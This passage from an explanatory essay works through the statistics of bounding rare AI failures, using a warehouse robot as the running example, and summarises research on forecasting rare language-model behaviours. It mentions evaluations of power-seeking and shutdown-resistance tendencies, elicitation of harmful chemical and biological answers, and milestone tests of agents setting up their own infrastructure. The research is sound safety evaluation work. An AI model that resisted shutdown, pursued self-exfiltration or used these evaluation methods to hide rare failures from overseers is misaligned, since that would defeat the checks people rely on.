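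The assessors estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest bands such as orders of magnitude because AI systems lack the failure records needed for precise probabilities. Such bands could help an assessor decide which risks to examine first, but they are too coarse to check whether the warehouse owner's limit is met. If two situations each fell in the band from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ collisions per trip, their combined rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the limit to twice it.

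A systematic search should find more situations than a discussion of familiar dangers would, but it does not show how many are missing. For "unknown unknowns", Wisakanto and colleagues recommend adaptive strategies and an ample buffer in the risk estimate, though the assessor still has to decide how large that buffer should be.

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop on such problems with 22 experts, focused on catastrophic misuse and loss of control of AI. They report that there is no objective criterion for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a developer compare two safety measures, but it cannot show that a system's risk is below a limit.

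Validation is also unsolved. Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but the catastrophes described by these models of AI risk have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as varying the inputs to see how much the results change, or comparing one step of a model with a controlled experiment. Neither would reveal a scenario the model leaves out. They also recommend comparing several models and having more confidence when the results agree. This helps less if all the modellers began with the same list of dangers, because their models would share its omissions.

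### Estimating the chance of something new

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, uses the situations people have seen to estimate how often new ones will appear. Let N be the number of episodes observed, and n₁ the number of situation types that appeared in exactly one of them. Then

chance that the next episode contains an unseen type ≈ n₁ / N.

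To see why, we can imagine that each recorded episode in turn came last. That episode would have shown something new only if it contained a type that appears in no other episode. If no episode contains more than one such type, this is true of exactly n₁ of the N episodes.

The same result follows from probabilities. Suppose type i appears in any one episode with probability πᵢ, independently of the other episodes. The average value of n₁/N is then

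sum over types of πᵢ × (1 − πᵢ)^(N − 1).

Each term is the chance that type i stays absent for N − 1 episodes and appears in the next. The sum is the expected number of new types in that episode. If an episode never contains more than one new type, the sum equals the chance of seeing a new type. Otherwise, it is an upper bound on that chance.

Suppose the warehouse owner reviews a year of logs, covering 10,000 trips, and finds five types of situation that occurred once each, such as a burst sprinkler. The estimate is 5/10,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, or about five trips in the coming year with something new. For collisions on those trips to stay within 10⁻⁶ per trip, the policy could fail on at most

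10⁻⁶ / (5 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.002

of them, or one in 500. That would leave nothing for the three listed situations, which already use 8 × 10⁻⁷. If they keep their share, the policy can fail on only one in 2,500 of the trips with something new. It currently fails in one sensor dropout in 1,000, and a dropout is a problem its developer knows about.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The coming trips resemble the recorded ones. A new building, a new season or a retrained policy could bring new situations more often.
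- The reviewer recognises a new type when it occurs. The pallet under the lamp would look like an ordinary trip until the robot hit somebody.
- The types have sensible boundaries. If the reviewer divided "spill" into water, oil and paint, more types would have occurred only once, and the estimate would rise.
- The count is large enough to be informative. If n₁ varies like a Poisson count, an observed five is compatible with an average anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7. At the upper end, the permitted failure rate falls from one in 500 to about one in 1,200.

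The estimate also gives only the arrival rate of unseen situations. The probability of a violation in those situations is harder to find, because nobody can simulate a situation they have not thought of. A developer could remove the five rare types from the training data, retrain the policy and test it on simulated versions of them. The result would be relevant if the situations still missing are about as difficult as those five, but they could be much harder.

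### Allowing for what is missing

The owner could add a fourth row to the table for everything else, with an arrival rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. If the violation probability in that row were one in 100, it would contribute 5 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per trip, five times the limit. At one in 2,500, the robot would just meet its target. The decision to approve the robot would therefore depend mostly on a guess. Leaving the row out is worse, because that treats its contribution as zero.

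A safeguard that works regardless of what causes the danger reduces the need for that guess. The blackout rule is partly such a safeguard, because a plant that can cope without alternating current for some hours is protected against causes of power loss that nobody listed. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic assessment with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. They argue that AI needs both, but that strong guarantees about the behaviour of current models are difficult because the models are opaque.

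The warehouse owner can get part of such a guarantee without understanding the policy. Suppose a fence with locked gates prevents 99% of collisions with people, whatever the policy does. Even with the pessimistic fourth row, the total would fall from 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ per trip. The owner would lose the benefit of having people and robots work in the same aisles. The fence could also fail in a way nobody listed, such as a contractor removing a panel, but an engineer can inspect a fence much more easily than a neural network.

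The owner can also count every collision, whether or not its cause is on the list, and compare the count with the prediction. This is a weak check for one robot, because even at ten times the limit it would have no collisions in about 90% of years. A fleet of 1,000 robots makes ten million trips a year, so eight collisions would be expected from the three listed situations. If the maker recorded 30, either the estimates would be wrong or the list would be missing a situation, and any collisions that fitted no row would show what to add. The maker would learn this only after the robots had hit people, but recording milder events as well, such as scraping a pallet, could reveal some missing situations earlier.

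## How much evidence each factor needs

About 100 people a year step into the path of a single warehouse robot. If the robot hits one in 20,000 of them, the first collision would take 200 years, on average. But a tester can push a dummy into the robot's path, or simulate this, as often as she likes, so she can measure the conditional violation probability without waiting for dangerous situations to occur. This is the main practical gain from splitting the risk into two factors.

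### Tests without a failure

Suppose the robot passes n independent tests without a collision. If its violation probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on p is

p ≤ 3/n.

Putze and colleagues criticise a car standard whose formula for test length, −ln(1 − α)/R, is the same rule solved for the amount of testing. They regard it as well known that developers cannot test an automated car's rate of harm directly by mileage, and they recommend breaking the risk into parts to reduce the effort.

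To show that the robot hits at most one in 20,000 people who step out (5 × 10⁻⁵), the tester needs about 60,000 encounters without a hit. At one a minute, that takes 1,000 hours, or six weeks of nonstop testing. The equivalent limit per trip is 5 × 10⁻⁷, and showing that the robot meets it in ordinary operation would take six million trips without a hit, which is 600 years of work for one robot.

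Six million trips contain about 60,000 encounters with people who step out. Staging those encounters removes only the uneventful driving between them, which reduces the number of trips needed by a factor of 100. The reduction is a factor of 10,000 for sensor dropouts and 10 for blocked aisles.

The tester can also check the total over all three situations. If she runs nᵢ tests of situation i, the probability of seeing no failures is about exp(−(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃)). If she sets each nᵢ to 3 × situation i's arrival rate / target, a robot whose total exceeds the target will pass less than 5% of the time.

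| Situation | Clean tests to show the total is within 10⁻⁶ per trip | Clean tests to show each situation is within a third of 10⁻⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person steps out | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Blocked aisle | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| Sensor dropout | 300 | 900 |
| Total | 330,300 | 990,900 |

Fixed shares therefore triple the amount of testing in this case.

A robot must be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A robot at the limit, which hits one person in 20,000, has a 95% chance of at least one collision in 60,000 tests, and one that is ten times safer still fails about a quarter of the time. If the tester allows one collision, she needs about 95,000 tests, and the safer robot then passes 92% of the time. She has to choose between these rules before testing starts. If she plans 60,000 tests and adds 35,000 more only after seeing a collision, a robot at the limit has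 two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### What staged tests have to match

The bound applies only to the kind of encounter the tester stages. Suppose another policy hits one person in a million when they step out at a distance, and two in 1,000 when they step out right in front of the robot. One encounter in ten is of the close kind, so the true average is

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 0.002 = 2 × 10⁻⁴.

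If the tester stages only distant encounters, she has a 94% chance of seeing no collision in 60,000 tests. She would then report a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the true collision probability per encounter. At the true probability and 0.01 encounters per trip, the robot would hit people who step out 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per trip, twice the owner's limit for all situations together. With the right mix of distances, she would expect 12 collisions in the same number of tests.

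Repeating a scene adds little if the policy always responds to it the same way. If the tester runs 600 scenes 100 times each, she has at most 600 independent tests, and the bound is 3/600, or one in 200.

Simulated failures also have to match real ones. Suppose nine in ten of the robot's real collisions involve glare, which the simulator leaves out. A simulated bound of 5 × 10⁻⁵ would then correspond to 5 × 10⁻⁴ in the warehouse. Op den Camp and de Gelder want developers of automated cars to document how they validated their models of sensors, vehicles and people, and to check simulations against physical tests. A few hundred physical tests can show whether the simulator gets stopping distances right, because every test produces one, but they could easily miss a rare kind of glare.

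Ordinary operation removes the need to choose a mix of situations, but it produces very few failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes this limitation in OpenAI's "deployment simulation", which tests language models on prompts like those that users send. The method estimates how common a behaviour is, but its estimates are less precise when the behaviour is rare.

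Staged tests also don't measure the arrival rate. If people step out three times as often as the owner believes, a correct bound of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter allows 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per trip instead of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

### Uncertainty in the product

Both factors are estimates, so their product is uncertain too. A gamma distribution can describe the uncertainty in the arrival rate, as it does for reactors. Analysts usually describe the conditional probability, p, with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. If they start by treating every value of p as equally likely, x failures in n tests give a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1. Its mean is (x + 1)/(n + 2), and when no test has failed, its 95th percentile is close to 3/n.

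Suppose a robot has one sensor dropout in 10,000 logged trips, and an updated policy gets through 3,000 staged dropouts without a collision. With the Jeffreys prior, the arrival rate has a gamma distribution with α = 1.5 and β = 10,000. With a uniform prior, the conditional probability has a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 3,001.

| | Arrival rate per trip | Conditional violation probability | Expected collisions per trip |
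| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 95th percentile | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The means multiply because the two estimates come from separate data. The percentiles don't. Multiplying them would give 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, a value that the product has less than a 1% chance of exceeding, because both factors would rarely be so high at once. An analyst can find the correct percentile by drawing many pairs of values and multiplying each pair. With these parameters there is also a close approximation:

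chance that the product exceeds r = (1 + z) × exp(−z), where z = 2 × √(10,000 × 3,000 × r).

If the owner allows 10⁻⁷ collisions per trip from dropouts, the mean is half the allowance, but the 95th percentile is almost twice the allowance. The true value has a 14% chance of exceeding the allowance. The mean would meet the allowance after about 1,500 clean tests, while the 95th percentile would need about 5,600.

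The mean is the right figure for an owner who wants to know how many collisions to expect, and the 95th percentile suits a regulator who wants to be fairly sure that this particular robot meets the limit. The 95th percentile isn't always the stricter test. Suppose the policy has a 3% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it hit somebody in one dropout in 20, and is otherwise perfect. With 10⁻⁴ dropouts per trip, the mean is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per trip, which exceeds the limit, but the 95th percentile is zero because there is a 97% chance that the flaw doesn't exist.

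### Forecasting from near-failures

A test that records only whether the robot hit somebody discards useful information, such as how close it came. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of closeness to failure to predict what will happen in a much larger deployment. A language model can give different answers to the same query, and the paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows an unwanted behaviour. This corresponds to v(s), the chance that an entry beginning in state s ends in a violation. The elicitation probability can be above zero even if no answer in the test was harmful.

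Their method takes the following steps:

- Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small evaluation set.
- Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
- Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed it.
- Extend the line to the score that one query in n should exceed, where n is the size of the deployment.

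The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these maxima approaches one of three forms. The Gumbel distribution, one of the three, has this kind of tail.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose one evaluation query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, so the factor is 2/3. The forecast is then 10^(−2.67), or 0.002, for one query in 10,000 and 10^(−1.78), or 0.017, for one in 100,000.

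Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models, which had no safety training. They mostly measured the probability of one specified harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because they could calculate this directly without sampling thousands of answers. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal model to all the evaluation queries instead of the ten highest. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

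| Forecast | Evaluation queries | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability in 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 100 to 1,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of queries above a fixed probability | 100 to 1,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last row is the closest to a per-episode violation probability, and its error is a factor of about 20. For the highest elicitation probability, the average error is a factor of 50, although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The line gave too low a value in 34% of cases and the log-normal model in 72%.

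The method did better when the probabilities were larger. Its average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude in a smaller experiment with sampled answers, and 0.06 on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. These results support using the forecasts as an early warning, but an error of a factor of 20 or 50 is far too large to show that a robot meets a safety limit.

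All the queries in each test came from the same source, so Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users start asking different things. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation sets.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven language models. The ten highest scores contain no information about kinds of input missing from the evaluation set, so the line describes only the common kinds. A curved tail can cause errors in either direction. Random variation in the highest scores usually raises the forecast, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

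Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model to make the forecast more accurate. They split the training inputs into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment, then train the model to reduce the forecast's error. They block changes that would improve the forecast by making an input riskier. In a reinforcement learning task where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding rare traps, their method reduced the squared error on new layouts by a factor of 14. Ordinary training for higher reward achieved a similar reduction, so their method had no clear advantage there. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, their method reduced the error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that directly reduced risk.

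Better estimates for individual queries would also help. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model counts as a thousandth of a failure. They can estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would usually contain no failures.

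They also show that checking one answer per query can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful queries. With 10,000 sampled answers per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so precise estimates for one set of wordings may not apply to another.

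### Testing a task in stages

Some violations require several steps in sequence, and a tester can examine each step separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that might complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure, with k milestones in a fixed order. The tester puts the agent in a prepared state at the start of each milestone and lets it try several times. If every attempt fails, the result is a "clean sheet".

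What this shows about a longer campaign depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Let pᵢ be its chance of passing milestone i in one attempt, and B the total number of attempts. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning,

P(it completes the task) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

The agent needs an unbroken run of k successes, and B attempts contain B − k + 1 places where such a run could fit. If the agent keeps all its progress, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts, so the first factor becomes the number of ways to choose k attempts from B. Tasks with some checkpoints fall between these cases.

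Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyze a published record in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They limit the probability of completing the task to 1% across all permitted attempts, at 97.5% confidence. For an uninterrupted run, the worst case consistent with the record is a success probability of 0.088 at each milestone, which gives 0.088⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵, for the whole task. If failure erases all progress, the bound permits 166 attempts, because 166 × 6 × 10⁻⁵ is just under 0.01. A more exact computer calculation permits 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports only ten attempts.

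The gap is much larger in longer campaigns. For a million attempts and a limit of one in 10,000, showing that the four-milestone task meets the limit takes about 1,200 tests, all failed, if a failure erases all progress, and 16 million if it erases none. In both cases, the tests should be divided equally among the milestones.

Multiplying the milestone probabilities makes these tests much more informative than tests of the whole task. Forty failed runs of the complete task would bound the chance of success in one run at only 8.8%, about 1,500 times the figure from the forty milestone tests. This advantage depends on three assumptions:

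- The agent passes the milestones in order and has no other route to the goal.
- Every attempt uses up part of the budget.
- Whatever has happened so far, the chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than the chance measured in the tests.

The third assumption is the most doubtful, and the tests do not check it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with a shared cause. Suppose a hidden condition holds in a fraction r of campaigns, and the agent passes every milestone when it holds and none otherwise. Tests in separate campaigns would give a success probability of r at each of two milestones, which suggests a probability of r² for completing both in two attempts, but the true probability is r. If any such dependence is possible, forty milestone tests provide no more evidence than forty complete runs would.

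An agent that reaches a milestone by itself may also have learned something along the way that is missing from the prepared state. The paper cites a 2024 analysis by Højmark and colleagues, who reported that milestone methods can underestimate success on the whole task.

The warehouse robot's safeguards allow a similar calculation. Suppose the robot injures someone only if its policy fails to brake and a separate touch-sensitive bumper then fails to stop it in time. A thousand tests of each safeguard without a failure would bound the product of the two failure probabilities at about 2 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence, while 2,000 failure-free tests of the whole robot would give a much weaker bound of 1.5 × 10⁻³. But the bumper tests would have to use the speeds and distances at which the policy fails. If the policy has never failed in a test, the tester has to guess what those are.

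### Evidence after retraining

Nuclear analysts can accumulate evidence for decades because reactors change slowly. Johnson and Ma have records from 3,125 reactor critical years, but their five-year baseline for general transients at pressurised-water reactors leaves out 85% of the operating time from 1988 to 2020. They also test whether the number of events within each baseline varies from year to year more than chance would explain.

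A developer might retrain a robot every week, but 60,000 physical tests take six weeks. Retraining can change the robot's response to any scene, so a clean record for the old policy does not by itself bound the new policy's violation probability.

Similar behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence that rare failures are unchanged. In their password game, Schwarzer and Niekum's training lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against risk did, but it changed the model's first-word probabilities on ordinary prompts less than a hundredth as much. This update reduced risk, but another could make rare failures worse with equally little visible effect.

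Some evidence is more likely to remain valid when the policy changes. Tests of the brakes and bumper remain valid if the hardware is the same and the new policy uses it at similar speeds. Counts of people crossing the aisles remain useful while the warehouse and its workers' habits stay the same, but the robot's encounter rate needs rechecking because its route may have changed. The simulator's validation also still applies within the range of conditions it covered.

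In simulation, the tester may be able to repeat all 60,000 encounters after every update. She needs scenes that the developer has not used for training, since a policy can learn to handle the particular scenes in a test. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. If the developer submits 20 versions, each exactly at the limit, and releases the first to pass, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64%.

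The old physical tests can still support part of a new bound if the tester compares the two policies in the same simulated encounters. Whenever both choose the same actions throughout, the outcome is the same. Therefore

new violation probability ≤ old violation probability + share of encounters that differ × violation probability in those encounters.

Suppose the policies differ in 1% of encounters. If the new policy passes 3,000 staged tests drawn from that 1%, its probability of a violation in those encounters is at most 0.001, which adds 10⁻⁵ to the old bound of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The new bound is 6 × 10⁻⁵, with 90% confidence because either the old or the new set of tests could have missed violations by chance. Adding only 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 tests if the encounters were chosen at random. This approach is much less useful after a major retraining, when the policies may differ in almost every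 encounter.

An owner could instead rely on a judgement that the update probably did no harm. Suppose she is 90% sure that the violation probability is unchanged, and otherwise expects it to be one in 1,000. After 60,000 clean tests of the old policy, the mean for the new one is

0.9 × (1/60,000) + 0.1 × 0.001 = 1.15 × 10⁻⁴,

more than twice the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. If the new policy then passes 3,000 tests of its own, the doubt falls to about 0.6% and the mean to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. The old evidence would have saved 57,000 tests, provided that 90% was a reasonable starting figure. A history of harmless updates could support it, but 20 in a row would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of updates do harm, and only if the next update is like the previous ones.
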